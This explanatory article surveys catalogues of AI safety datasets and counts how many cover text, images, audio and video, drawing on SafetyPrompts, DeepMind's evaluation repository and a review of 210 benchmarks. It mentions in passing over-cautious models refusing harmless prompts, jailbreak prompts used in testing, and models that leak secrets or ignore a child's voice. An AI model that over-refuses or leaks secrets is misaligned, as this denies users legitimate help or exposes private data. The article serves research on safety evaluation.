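# Counting Open AI Safety Datasets by Modality

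## Safety datasets, modalities and catalogues

AI safety datasets are published collections of items that researchers use to test AI systems for harmful behaviour or to train them to avoid it. Most of the items are written prompts for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind text chatbots. Newer systems also take in or produce images, speech and video, and a smaller group of datasets covers these. The form of the content (text, image, audio or video) is called its modality. Several groups of researchers have tried to list all the safety datasets, and some sorted their lists by modality.

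### What is in a safety dataset

Text datasets have the best documentation. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 open datasets for LLM safety, all of them text, released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 88 contain chat-style prompts (open questions or instructions), 24 contain multiple-choice questions, and nine, mostly from the early years, contain sentence fragments for a model to complete. The smallest has 40 prompts, handwritten to test whether a model would produce hate speech. The largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program generated from answers to an international survey of values. Researchers made 112 of the 144 purely for testing, and only six consist of examples of good conversation for training.

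The five items below are inventions, and harmless ones. Real datasets contain much uglier material, but the structure is the same.

| Case | Model receives | Model produces | Invented item | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Text | Text | "Write a note that will make our new colleague feel unwelcome." | Does the model decline, or suggest something kinder? |
| Image generation | Text | Image | "A family eating breakfast" | Do a hundred pictures all show the same sort of family? |
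| Image question answering | Image and text | Text | Photo of a ladder leaning on a power line, with the question "Where should I start painting?" | Does the answer mention the power line? |
| Spoken request | Audio | Text or audio | A small child's voice asks, "How do I light the barbecue?" | Does the model send the child to an adult? |
| Video | Video and text | Text | Clip from a cook's head camera: a metal bowl goes into the microwave. Question: "How many minutes?" | Does the model warn the cook before giving a time? |

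The wording of the ladder, barbecue and microwave questions is innocent, but the accompanying photo, voice or clip makes a careless answer dangerous. With the breakfast prompt, the risk comes from what the model adds, because a picture has to fill in details that a sentence can leave open. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) gives the example of an image of a "wedding", which must contain particular objects from a particular culture even if the prompt mentions none. One of its cases of representational harm is a system that draws only Christian churches when a user asks for "a house of worship".

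### Dataset, evaluation, open, modality

A dataset is only a collection of items. To get a result from it, a researcher also needs a metric, a rule for turning a system's responses into a score. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as either a set of model inputs with a metric or the application of some other method. Other methods include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and studies of how people interact with a system. Evaluation is therefore the broader term, and a week of red teaming may count as one without producing anything to download. A benchmark is usually one or more datasets plus a metric that a research community shares to compare systems, which is roughly how *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

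An open dataset is one that anybody can download. Röttger and colleagues included only datasets on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, whatever their licence. Fifteen of their 144 datasets have licences that forbid commercial use and another fifteen have no licence, so a company might not be able to use them even though they count as open.

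Input modality is the form of what a model receives, and output modality is the form of what it produces. The ladder item has image and text as input and text as output. Weidinger and colleagues sorted evaluations by output modality alone, which would put the ladder item under text, and listed the neglect of input as a limitation of their survey. Rauh and colleagues distinguished the modality of the evaluation from the modality of the model under test, since a tester can run a text-only test on a model that also handles images. Some evaluations, such as estimates of a model's carbon emissions, have no obvious modality.

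Input modality can also vary while the rest of a test stays the same. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that see from the wearer's viewpoint, gave each model the same video twice, once with the user's question in writing and once with it in synthetic speech. The output was text both times. The test therefore covers one modality when classified by output and three (video, text and speech) when classified by input.

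Much non-text material consists of converted prompts, which are written prompts turned into pictures of their words, generated images, or synthetic speech. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) renders 972 harmful requests from existing datasets in 24 ways each, including plain text, text on an image, generated video with a spoken request, and speech over noise. The result is 23,328 test items. This is useful for comparison because the same request appears in different forms, but such item counts are a poor guide to how much of the content is newly written.

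### Reviews, catalogues and comparison tables

The numbers in this field come from three kinds of source, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A systematic review searches for a body of work and codes it by stated rules, up to a cutoff date. Röttger and colleagues, whose cutoff was 17 December 2024, began with 44 datasets they already knew and added 51 from researchers who answered their appeals on Twitter and Reddit. They then found 49 more through snowball search, which means checking the references of every paper collected so far. They rejected keyword search because terms like "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results and still miss relevant work, such as papers on bias that never use the word "safety". Rauh and colleagues did search academic databases by keyword, and they also searched through citations and took submissions through an online form,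 with a cutoff of 15 December 2023. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks but stopped at saturation, the point where further papers add little that is new, so 210 is the size of their sample and not the total number of safety benchmarks.

Readers can check a review's rules and argue with them, but its count goes out of date. When *SafetyPrompts* appeared in conference proceedings on 11 April 2025, its count was almost four months old, in a field that had produced 59 new open text datasets during 2024.

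Living catalogues, public lists that their maintainers keep adding to, are an answer to that problem. SafetyPrompts.com, the living catalogue from which Röttger and colleagues drew their review, went online in January 2024 with the original 44 entries. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes another, a spreadsheet that had 176 entries when Solanke classified its benchmarks by complexity and 195 by the time of the paper. A count from a living catalogue means little without the date it was read, and the entry rules may be looser or may shift as maintainers change their minds. Still, a living catalogue is often the only source available for a question about the present.

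The simplest source is the comparison table. A paper that introduces a new benchmark normally has a table comparing it with earlier ones, with a column for modality. The authors have usually looked closely at the benchmarks they list, but they list only a few. Pan and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for speech models, lists six, and *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026), a test that combines images with sound, lists four. Across these 17 rows, only two benchmarks, VA-SafetyBench and AudioTrust, appear in more than one table, and none of the four in *MCBench* appears in the other two. Each group chose benchmarks that make its own contribution stand out, which is reasonable in a paper but makes the tables a poor basis for counting all the datasets.

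The tables also use different modality codes. V stands for video in Pan's and Wang's tables, but for vision in Luong's, where the items are static images. Luong and colleagues also label their own benchmark "A+V", for audio and vision, although every item includes a sentence of text. Merging the three columns without reading the captions would give the wrong totals.

### Why the form of an item matters

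Sorting datasets by modality is useful because text tests can replace the others only in part. When the harm is in the words, a text prompt converted into speech or pictures remains harmful, and a model's training on text may carry over as well. Wang and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in writing. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clear speech.

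But the transfer is uneven. On requests to repeat or reformat secrets such as account numbers, the same model leaked the secret in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clear speech. Pan and colleagues, using their 24 renderings, scored harmful answers only where a model had demonstrably understood the item. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of harmful answers was about 4% when an item came in a single modality and about 29% when it combined text and sound with a picture or video. So a text result is weak evidence about the other forms, even when the content is the same.

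Some harms come from the combination of text and image, so text alone cannot capture them. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. Neither the caption nor the photo of the people would fail a safety check on its own. The idea goes back to *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), in which "love the way you smell today" is a kind sentence by itself but an insult beside a picture of a skunk.

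Kiela and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 memes. For a hateful meme, they looked for the smallest change to the picture or caption that made it harmless, and included the altered version too, so that a system using only the text or only the images would get many of them wrong. On a test set that was half hateful, a text-only classifier reached 62.8% accuracy and the best system using both text and images reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for people. Those systems date from 2020, and the dataset's design has remained in use longer than they have.

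Luong and colleagues extended it to three modalities. Each scenario combines an image, a sound clip and a sentence, and they wrote it from an explicit rule of the form "if this and this, then unsafe". Changing one or two conditions produces a safe version. Guessing would score 50%, and the best models they tabulated, none of them a current flagship, averaged about 64.5%. Accuracy rose when they replaced the image with a written description, which suggests that many of the errors came from failing to extract the relevant facts from the image.

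One response to that last result is to convert everything into text and use existing text tests. Rauh and colleagues recommend this as a low-effort first step for evaluating a system's outputs, with speech transcribed and images captioned before a text evaluation is applied. They also warn that a transcript loses prosody, the way in which someone says a thing, and with it sarcasm. It loses the identity of the voice too, so a text test can miss a fake recording of a real person, which may wrong that person whatever the words are. Captions add errors of their own. If a captioning system tends to describe anyone on a motorcycle as a man, a tester who uses its captions to study gender bias will partly be measuring the captioner's bias.

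The same losses occur on the input side. In *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out that "I feel so good" means different things in a cheerful, angry or depressed voice, and that a speech recogniser feeding an LLM loses this difference. From 180 transcripts whose text alone did not reveal any risk, they made 1,800 recordings, half of them risky only because of the delivery or the speaker. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, did barely better than chance at telling the risky recordings from the others.

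Wang and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that a text test can miss a safety problem in speech. They took requests that any adult might make, such as how to drill a hole in a wall, checked that each was harmless in writing, and recorded them in a child's voice. They also reminded every model beforehand that the speaker's voice might matter. GPT-4o-Audio answered all of these requests as though an adult had asked. The best audio model, Gemini-3-Flash, acknowledged the child in 49.3% of cases. When the researchers instead gave three text models the transcript with the words "The speaker is a child" added, the safest of the three responses took account of the child 92.5% of the time. A text test would therefore have found no problem. Wang and colleagues released these items as audio only, since a written version would remove the voice cue being tested. Training can apparently narrow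 the gap. In *ParaBridge* (2026), a speech model trained to act on such cues reassured a fearful speaker and matched the mood of an excited one who used the same words, while the model without this training gave both much the same reply.

Anyone testing a system that processes audio or video, or generates images, needs to know how many safety datasets exist for each modality and what those numbers mean. Text has far more datasets than any other modality, though the counts do not all cover the same things.

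## The first counts across modalities

The earliest counts to cover text, images, audio and video together came from Google DeepMind. Weidinger and colleagues published a survey in October 2023, and Rauh and colleagues followed with a more formal review covering work up to December of that year. All thirteen people who wrote the survey also worked on the review, and the team kept its findings in one public spreadsheet with roughly one row per evaluation. The two sets of counts therefore come from earlier and later versions of the same list, and where they agree it is largely because they share most of their entries.

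### The survey of October 2023

Weidinger and colleagues, together with their reviewers, pooled every safety benchmark and test method they knew of up to 10 October 2023, without searching databases. Each entry had to be an academic paper or online report that presented an evaluation, with or without a dataset. It also had to include results from a generative AI system, meaning one that produces new text, images or sound. The list left out tests that could have been run on a chatbot but had not been, and a few existing tests for harmful video.

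The team then coded each evaluation by the modality of the output it tested, the area of harm it covered, and how much context it took into account. The areas of harm were representation and toxicity (stereotyping, leaving groups out, abuse), misinformation, information and safety (leaks of private data, hazardous know-how), malicious use (fraud, weapons), human autonomy and integrity (manipulation, loss of control), and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For context, a capability evaluation covers the system alone, a human-interaction evaluation covers people using it, and a systemic evaluation covers effects on society, the economy or the environment.

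Under these rules, 75% of the evaluations targeted text output, four evaluations targeted audio, and none targeted video. In representation harm, the area with the most entries, 60 of the 83 evaluations covered text only. Coverage was also narrow in content. Fourteen of the 83 tested whether a system ties occupations to men or women, and six of those tested nothing else. Several discrimination benchmarks covered only binary gender or skin colour and omitted age, religion, nationality, disability and class.

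The survey's list of findings swaps the descriptions of the "context gap" and the "multimodal gap". The context gap is the shortage of evaluations that go beyond the system itself, and the multimodal gap is the shortage of evaluations for anything other than text. The discussion after the list describes both correctly, as does the summary on DeepMind's website by Weidinger and Isaac (2023). *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, as the summary is titled, also gives figures for the context gap, reporting that 85.6% of the evaluations assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

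Weidinger and Isaac added that the multimodal gap was "only widening" as single models began to handle several modalities. They argued that when a model that used to write text also starts to read pictures and speak, it can fail in new ways, so an unchanged stock of tests covers less of what it does. That is plausible, but it does not mean that text's share of the evaluations was rising. Their survey could not show such a trend because it had one cutoff date, and they gave no earlier count for comparison.

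### The search up to December 2023

Pooling what colleagues know will produce mostly tests for text if most of those colleagues work on language models. The review by Rauh and colleagues is useful mainly because the team searched for evaluations it did not already know.

They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of major AI policy organisations for work published between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Their keywords combined the areas of harm, the names of well-known generative models, and general terms such as "audit", "impact assessment" and "human-computer interaction". They also read those models' system cards (developers' reports on a model's risks and the tests they ran), looked for later papers that cited work already on the list, and invited submissions through a public online form. They still included only evaluations that had results from a generative system.

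The search brought the total to more than 200 evaluations, but there were still only four of audio output and none of video. The number for representation and toxicity rose from 83 to 95, of which 21 measured the link between gender and occupation. All four audio entries in the repository carry the date of the October survey, so a much wider search and more than two months of extra publications added no more. The low audio count is therefore unlikely to be due simply to whom the authors knew.

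The evidence for video is weaker. The search used the names of image generators such as DALL-E and Imagen, and audio systems such as Voicebox and MusicLM, but no video generators. The researchers could still have found a paper testing a video generator through the general keywords, a citation or the form, but they had fewer ways to find one, at a time when they themselves described video generation as steadily improving. The count of zero shows that such evaluations were very rare in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had published one.

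Rauh and colleagues also argued that a missing combination of harm and modality is useful for developers to know about, because it means no ready-made test exists. They cautioned that the harm may still have been assessed, since their list covers only published evaluations and a company may have kept its results private.

### Evaluations by area of harm

The repository has 250 rows, 199 with the October cutoff and 51 with the December one. One publication can have several rows, so the number of rows is not quite the number of evaluations. The system card for GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, has separate rows for different harms. A paper on sexual objectification in image models has three rows, as does one on demographic bias in collections of captioned images. Repeats like these partly explain why the repository has 101 rows for representation and toxicity, while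 Rauh and colleagues reported 95 evaluations.

In the table below, "label" means that the system under test sorts material into categories, such as hateful and not hateful. "Other or none" is mostly for studies with no output to classify, such as audits of training data or estimates of carbon emissions.

| Area of harm | Text output | Image output | Audio output | Label | Other or none | All rows |
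|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | 66 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 101 |
| Misinformation | 35 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 50 |
| Information and safety | 27 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 35 |
| Human autonomy and integrity | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Malicious use | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Several areas or other | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
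| Total | 173 | 33 | 1 | 19 | 24 | 250 |

Text is the most common modality in every area where the outputs have one. Images are a distant second, and 20 of the 33 image rows concern representation and toxicity. Many of these test which skin colours, sexes and cultures image generators depict, and how they depict them. No row on manipulation or other harms to autonomy has image or audio output. Only three image rows concern malicious use, although fake pictures are among the most familiar misuses of generative models.

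The table has only one row under audio output, which seems to contradict the published count of four. However, the repository has a separate column for the kind of model under test, and exactly four rows are marked audio there. One tests whether MusicLM, Google's system for composing music from a description, has memorised its training recordings. Two are for telling synthetic audio from real: a classifier that Meta built for its Voicebox speech generator, and a dataset named Fake-or-Real. The last estimates the energy that audio generators use. None of the four tests whether a system that talks will say something harmful, so few if any were usable for someone building a voice assistant at the end of 2023.

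Two other rows involve speech but do not count towards audio. Both concern speech recognition, and one is a study of racial disparities in how well it works. Speech recognition outputs text, so both rows count as text when coded by output.

The same rule affects the survey's best-known figure. Of the 199 October rows, 145 have text as output and another five have a system labelling written text, which makes 150, or 75%, the share that Weidinger and colleagues published. Counting the rows for representation harm in the same way gives 60 out of 83, which also matches. But ten of those 60 take pictures or speech as input, including a study of racial bias in image captioning and tests of whether GPT-4V guesses people's demographic traits from photographs of their faces. "Text only" in the survey therefore means that the output is text, and readers who assume the input is text too will overestimate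 how many tests use only text.

Of the 250 rows, 24 combine text output with an image or speech input, like the question about the ladder and the power line in the previous section. Twenty-two of these use images, and nine of the 22 refer by name to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4V. So a good part of the material then available for models that read images came from OpenAI's release of a single product. Some of it consisted of older photograph collections, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, which OpenAI used for a new purpose.

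Of the 51 rows from the later search, 33 concern text, seven have image output and none concerns audio. By the survey's counting method, they lowered text's share of the whole repository only slightly, from 75% in October to 73%. The drop means little, because two months is too short to show a trend and a wider search finds old work as well as new.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The repository counts evaluations, and only some of them are datasets. The team classed 152 of the 250 rows as benchmarking. The others include red-teaming exercises, experiments with users, human ratings of outputs, and economic forecasts. Even the benchmarking rows may not correspond to something a researcher can download. Meta's classifier for synthetic speech, for example, is listed with the note "Facebook internal". The repository's total is therefore not comparable with the 144 open text datasets counted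 by Röttger and colleagues.

Rauh and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their review. They searched only for publications in English, stopped on a fixed date in a fast-moving field, and expected to have missed some evaluations within those bounds. They did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, so a weak test counts as much as a careful one. The language limit would affect the balance between modalities only if work in other languages had a different mix, and neither publication shows whether it does.

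Carbon estimates, audits of training data and studies of how chatbots may affect employment have no obvious modality because they don't directly evaluate a model's output. Rauh and colleagues classified such evaluations by the output of the system under study, which explains how an energy estimate for audio generators could be one of the four audio evaluations. The rule is consistent, but the totals are so small that excluding the energy study would reduce the audio count by a quarter.

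The counts also give every evaluation the same weight, whatever it covers. Rauh and colleagues traced how a narrow focus on gender and occupation spread from text tests to image tests. Winogender and WinoBias, two test sets from 2018, check whether a language model attaches a pronoun to the right person in a sentence. Because the sentences mention occupations, developers began to use the test sets as general measures of social bias. OpenAI then drew on the same framework to examine images in the DALL-E 2 system card, and researchers who wrote new tests for image generators also chose gender and occupation. Several of the image evaluations counted under representation harm therefore measure something that text tests already measured. An image model might pass them and still draw the same kind of body whenever a user asks for a beautiful person. Rauh and colleagues mention beauty standards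 as something that text may leave out but a picture always shows.

Both groups were firm that the distribution does not reflect where harm is likely. They attributed it mainly to the early and rapid spread of systems that write text. Their best counterexample is voice. Training recordings probably contain more of some dialects than others, and earlier research had shown that speech recognition works less well for some dialects. Speech generators could easily produce better speech in some accents than in others too, yet the team found no tool for checking this in generative systems.

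### The term "modality gap"

Weidinger and colleagues wrote of a "multimodal gap", which Rauh and colleagues renamed the "modality gap". The second name lasted. It refers to the shortage of safety evaluations for modalities other than text.

Their definition covers both the shortage of evaluations for images, audio or video on their own and the shortage for combinations, such as an illustrated article or a video with sound and subtitles. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other, because some harms, like that of the skunk caption, exist only in the combination. Rauh and colleagues also warned that systems spanning several modalities may be easier to attack, because people have built fewer safeguards for them and explored their weaknesses less.

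Researchers who study vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, also use the phrase "modality gap", but for something unrelated. These models convert each input into internal representations, which are long lists of numbers. The representations of images tend to sit apart from those of text, even when a picture and a sentence have the same meaning. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* (2025) uses "modality gap" for this distance. Because that paper is also about safety, a literature search for the phrase will return both meanings.

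### The repository after 2023

Weidinger and colleagues suggested that the repository might grow into a living resource, with evaluation makers adding their own work. Rauh and colleagues repeated the suggestion and kept a public form open for missing entries. The repository shows no sign of such growth, as every row carries one of the two 2023 cutoffs. Two of the December rows still list "Image" as the evaluation's layer, a mistake that regular maintenance would probably have caught.

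The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, describes the DeepMind repository as covering evaluations "as of late 2023" in *Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models*, its list of tools for developers, and recommends it to people who need more than the list offers. Of the list's 24 resources, 20 have a text tag, six a vision tag and five a speech tag. Three of the five speech resources, including the DeepMind repository, are general resources tagged for all three modalities.

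Rauh and colleagues published their review on 16 October 2024, ten months after its cutoff, and readers kept using its figures as if they were current. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (July 2025) gives the modality gap as one reason for building new testing tools, on the evidence that most of "more than 200 known AI safety evaluations" focus on text-based systems. That number matches the review's total from December 2023. Röttger and colleagues had already counted 59 new open text datasets from 2024 alone, so the number was far too low by July 2025.

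## Large catalogues that do not count modality

The best-known totals since DeepMind's review come from Röttger and colleagues, who listed 144 open datasets, and Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January 2026. Neither group reports how its entries divide between text, images, audio and video. Röttger's group included only text datasets, so their list can supply a total and a growth rate for text but can't be used to compare modalities. The 210 benchmarks cover a mix of modalities, and readers can sort them by modality because Yu's group published the full list.

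### The 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts

Röttger and colleagues had two team members check every candidate from their three rounds of searching. They defined safety broadly to include social and political bias, toxic or harmful content, hazardous tendencies such as flattery and power-seeking, moral values, and deliberate attacks on a model. They left out tests of general ability, as well as tests of factual accuracy unless these were directly linked to safety, as with misinformation.

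| Period | New datasets | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to 2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 | 25 |
| 2022 | 17 | 42 |
| 2023 | 43 | 85 |
| 2024, to 17 December | 59 | 144 |

Of the 25 datasets from before 2022, 14 test for social bias. Röttger et al. link the moderate growth in 2021 and 2022 to the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, and the jump in 2023 to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the cutoff, 102 of the 144 datasets (71%) were less than two years old.

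The upward trend is clear, but the figures for single years are less certain. The review's codebook, which lists the facts recorded for each dataset, defines the publication date as that of the most recent version. XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that over-cautious models tend to refuse, came out as a preprint in August 2023 but is dated June 2024 in the catalogue. Such cases move datasets from 2023 into 2024 and make the latest growth look a little steeper. The review's counts also differ slightly, with 43 datasets for 2023 and 59 for 2024 in the text but 41 and 61 in the full list at the end.

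However, the search method probably missed the most datasets from the last year the review covers. References lead only to older work, so a dataset from the autumn of 2024 could enter the list only if the authors knew of it, somebody suggested it, or a very recent paper cited it.

Third, the two catalogues count different units. One publication by Bianchi and colleagues supplies six of the 144 datasets, and another by Perez and colleagues supplies four. Yu's group lists each of these publications as one entry. A ratio between the two totals would therefore be meaningless, even if both covered the same modalities.

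The count of 144 also excludes companies' private datasets. Röttger's group examined the release documents of 29 leading language models as of July 2024. Sixteen reported at least some numerical safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed private data. The number of text datasets in use must therefore be higher than 144.

### Text by rule, English by finding

The review excludes image datasets, audio datasets, and any dataset meant for a multimodal model, even if one of the modalities is text. Röttger and colleagues call these "natural expansions for future work" and name twelve examples, three each for images, audio, vision-language models and image generators. One of the audio examples, Fake-or-Real, is also among DeepMind's four audio entries.

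In effect, the rule counts a dataset as text only if both input and output are text. It excludes Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find written prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. DeepMind's survey looked at output alone, so the two groups mean different things by a text dataset.

Röttger's group also exclude datasets for models that write program code, but they apply the rule to each dataset separately, so they may list only part of a publication. They cite Meta's CyberSecEval, which tests whether a model writes insecure code, as an example of what they exclude. They do list its separate set of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks.

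SafetyPrompts contains no image or audio datasets because the review was limited to text before the search began, so their absence does not show how many exist. The review's data cannot be re-sorted to find out, because its codebook has 23 fields, including purpose, format, language, licence and publisher, but none for modality, which would have had the same value for every entry. The project's repository does list rejected datasets with the reasons for rejection, and some of them may be non-text. But a search that starts from text datasets and follows their references will find image and audio work only by accident, so a count of the rejects would be far too low.

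Röttger's group restricted its review to text but not to any language, so the share of English datasets is a finding in a way that the 100% share of text is not. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English and ten are only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each, and the other 16 combine English with further languages. The method may exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because appeals on Twitter and Reddit reach mostly people who read English.

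Other large compilations have the same limitation. *RedBench*, a collection for red teaming language models, merges 37 existing datasets into one of 29,362 prompts, with a common scheme of 22 risk categories and 19 domains. The scheme helps compare how language models handle different kinds of harmful request, but it classifies prompts by content, and neither total shows how many tests exist for models that take audio or video input.

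### SafetyPrompts.com after the review

The website could in principle have widened its scope after the review was finished. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) lists 149 datasets as of 4 April 2025. An archived mirror of the site from November 2025 shows the same date and total.

| Purpose | Review, December 2024 | Website, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad safety (several risks at once) | 53 | 55 |
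| Narrow safety (one specific risk) | 25 | 26 |
| Value alignment (moral and social values) | 23 | 23 |
| Social bias | 33 | 35 |
| Other, such as data for training content filters | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 144 | 149 |

All five additions are for language models. Three date from February 2025. PolygloToxicityPrompts came out in October 2024 and PHTest in September 2024, both before the review's cutoff, so the review missed some recent work, as its authors had expected.

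The scope has not widened. Röttger describes two loose criteria, relevance to chat applications of language models and relevance to their safety, and expresses most interest in collections of prompts. The review explicitly excludes images and audio, but the website leaves this exclusion unstated. Someone who reads only the website could easily take it for a catalogue of AI safety datasets in general and conclude that nobody makes image or audio ones.

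The new entries are also weak evidence about growth. Three datasets from the first three months of 2025 would be a steep fall from 59 in a year, but Röttger maintains the site alone, and the review described a new record in 2025 as very likely. A pause in updating is therefore a much more likely explanation than a pause in research. The mirror may also lag behind the original site. Either way, the last reliable yearly figure from this source is for 2024.

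### The review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how good safety benchmarks are, rather than how many exist. They searched the main machine-learning conferences, the archive of the computational linguistics conferences, two AI ethics conferences, and preprints. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and at least one term such as "safety", "bias", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read abstracts to remove papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark or were not in English.

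They coded the remaining benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. The patterns were methodological, such as how a benchmark specifies risks, which metric it uses and how it justifies the link to real harm. This is good evidence that the review caught the common faults, but not that the sample has the right proportion of image or audio benchmarks, because nobody checked for that.

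Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that are already known and understood, using prepared triggers such as fixed jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training). Another 33 look for new forms of expected risks, for instance by generating attacks automatically. Five cover problems that are familiar in other branches of machine learning but usually ignored in safety tests, and two uncovered behaviour that nobody had predicted. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the tests are isolated single exchanges, although people mostly use these systems over several turns and in some context. Most benchmarks (166, or 79%) rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

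None of this depends on modality, so a single question about a photograph and a single typed question both count towards the 68%. The review's main text gives no shares for text, images, audio or video. Yu's group does mention modality in its checklist for benchmark designers, which includes stating assumptions such as "English text only".

One of their worked examples is relevant to counting, however. They took published refusal rates for 20 language models and multiplied the failure rate for each kind of request by how often that kind occurs in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused similar shares of test prompts for sexual content (82.6%) and for violence and extremism (84.7%). But sexual requests made up about 5.9% of the real conversations and violent ones about 0.8%, so the expected rate of harmful answers was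 more than eight times as high for sexual content. The real conversations are not a representative sample, and the researchers present the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Similarly, a modality's share of the benchmarks does not measure its share of the risk, which also depends on how much people use each kind of system.

### Sorting the 210 by modality

The review's appendix has a row for every benchmark and columns for the features above, but no column for modality. A benchmark's title and subject are usually enough to infer its modality. The table below gives an approximate sorting, and another reader would probably classify a few benchmarks differently.

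| What the benchmark covers | Entries, roughly | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 158 | Stereotypes, toxic language, jailbreaks, privacy |
| Systems that take images or video and answer in text | 20 | Bias in vision-language models, invented details, jailbreaks that use pictures |
| Systems that recognise or measure things in images | 17 | Faces, deepfakes, medical scans, road scenes |
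| Systems that generate or enhance images | 3 | Quality and fairness of generated pictures |
| Audio | 0 | |
| Hard to place | 12 | Software flaws, driving simulators, tables of personal data |

About 40 of the 210 entries (19%) are therefore visual. Two of these are mainly about video, one covering traffic accidents seen from the driver's viewpoint and the other covering filters for harmful video. The share is similar in DeepMind's repository, where at least 55 of 250 rows (22%) involve an image as input or output. The two shares agree less closely than they appear to, because DeepMind's team included only tests of generative systems, while 17 of the 40 visual entries here test face recognition, deepfake detectors and similar systems. Without those 17 and the twelve entries that are hard to place, the visual share falls to about 13%.

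Some of the remaining entries are only loosely connected to safety. Yu and colleagues count any effort to reduce harm from AI as safety, and their search terms include "bias" and "trustworthy". The sample includes a test of whether models can answer questions about Korean images, another about dishes from around the world, and a third that tries to make general image tests more reliable. Röttger's group would have rejected all three as tests of ability, even if it had accepted image datasets.

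Such decisions can affect whether a study is included and how it is classified. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky's 2021 study of racial bias in image captioning is one of Röttger's named exclusions because it involves images. It is in the sample of 210, and the table above counts it as visual. DeepMind's survey appears to include the same study, classified as a text evaluation because a caption is text.

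The sample also overlaps with SafetyPrompts more than its different method would suggest. More than 90 of the 210 entries, or close to 60% of the text entries, come from publications whose datasets are among the 144. This is unsurprising, since 68 of the 144 datasets appeared at computational linguistics conferences, whose archive Yu's group searched. The two works therefore mostly cover the same text datasets, and the newer review mainly adds visual entries.

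The coders did a pilot round on 10 benchmarks to align their coding, and a second author checked each assignment. Some errors remain. UnQover, a test for stereotypes in question answering, has separate rows for its conference paper and its preprint, and the codes differ in three columns. A duplicate or a few disputed codes would not change a share of 81% much, but they would matter more for the sample's video and image generation categories, which have only two or three members each.

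The zero for audio is the least reliable count. The search covered no speech or computer vision conferences. It still found vision papers, including several from the main vision conferences, presumably because they had also been posted as preprints. Speech papers could have been found the same way, but they also had to contain the right search terms. The title of the paper that introduced Fake-or-Real includes "a dataset for synthetic speech detection" but neither "benchmark" nor any of the safety terms. Unless the abstract contained the required terms, this search would have missed the dataset, which DeepMind's team had already found.

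## What exists for images, audio and video

The large catalogues contain little information about image, audio and video datasets, so the best evidence comes from a review of datasets for image generators and from the comparison tables in papers that introduce new datasets. These papers usually describe earlier datasets as few, small or recent, which also helps to justify the new ones. As of December 2026, that description is still fair for audio, but it is no longer accurate for images and is becoming outdated for video.

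A test set of one or two thousand pictures or recordings is not small by the standards of text, though a training set of that size would be. Text datasets vary widely in size, but many of the test sets are modest. AdvBench, a list of harmful requests widely used by safety researchers, has 520, and the text datasets merged in RedBench contributed about 800 prompts each on average. Training sets tend to be larger. NVIDIA, for example, used Aegis 2.0, a dataset of about 30,000 written prompts and responses, to train a model that filters unsafe content.

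### Image generation

Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to do for image generators what Röttger and colleagues did for language models. Their paper, *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, covers eight datasets with 119,561 prompts in total.

Bavalatti's group describe their eight datasets as the most prominent open ones, so eight is not a count of everything that existed, despite the title. They give no search terms or inclusion criteria. They also use "open" more loosely than SafetyPrompts does, since they had to ask the creators for three of the eight, and those three hold 53% of the prompts.

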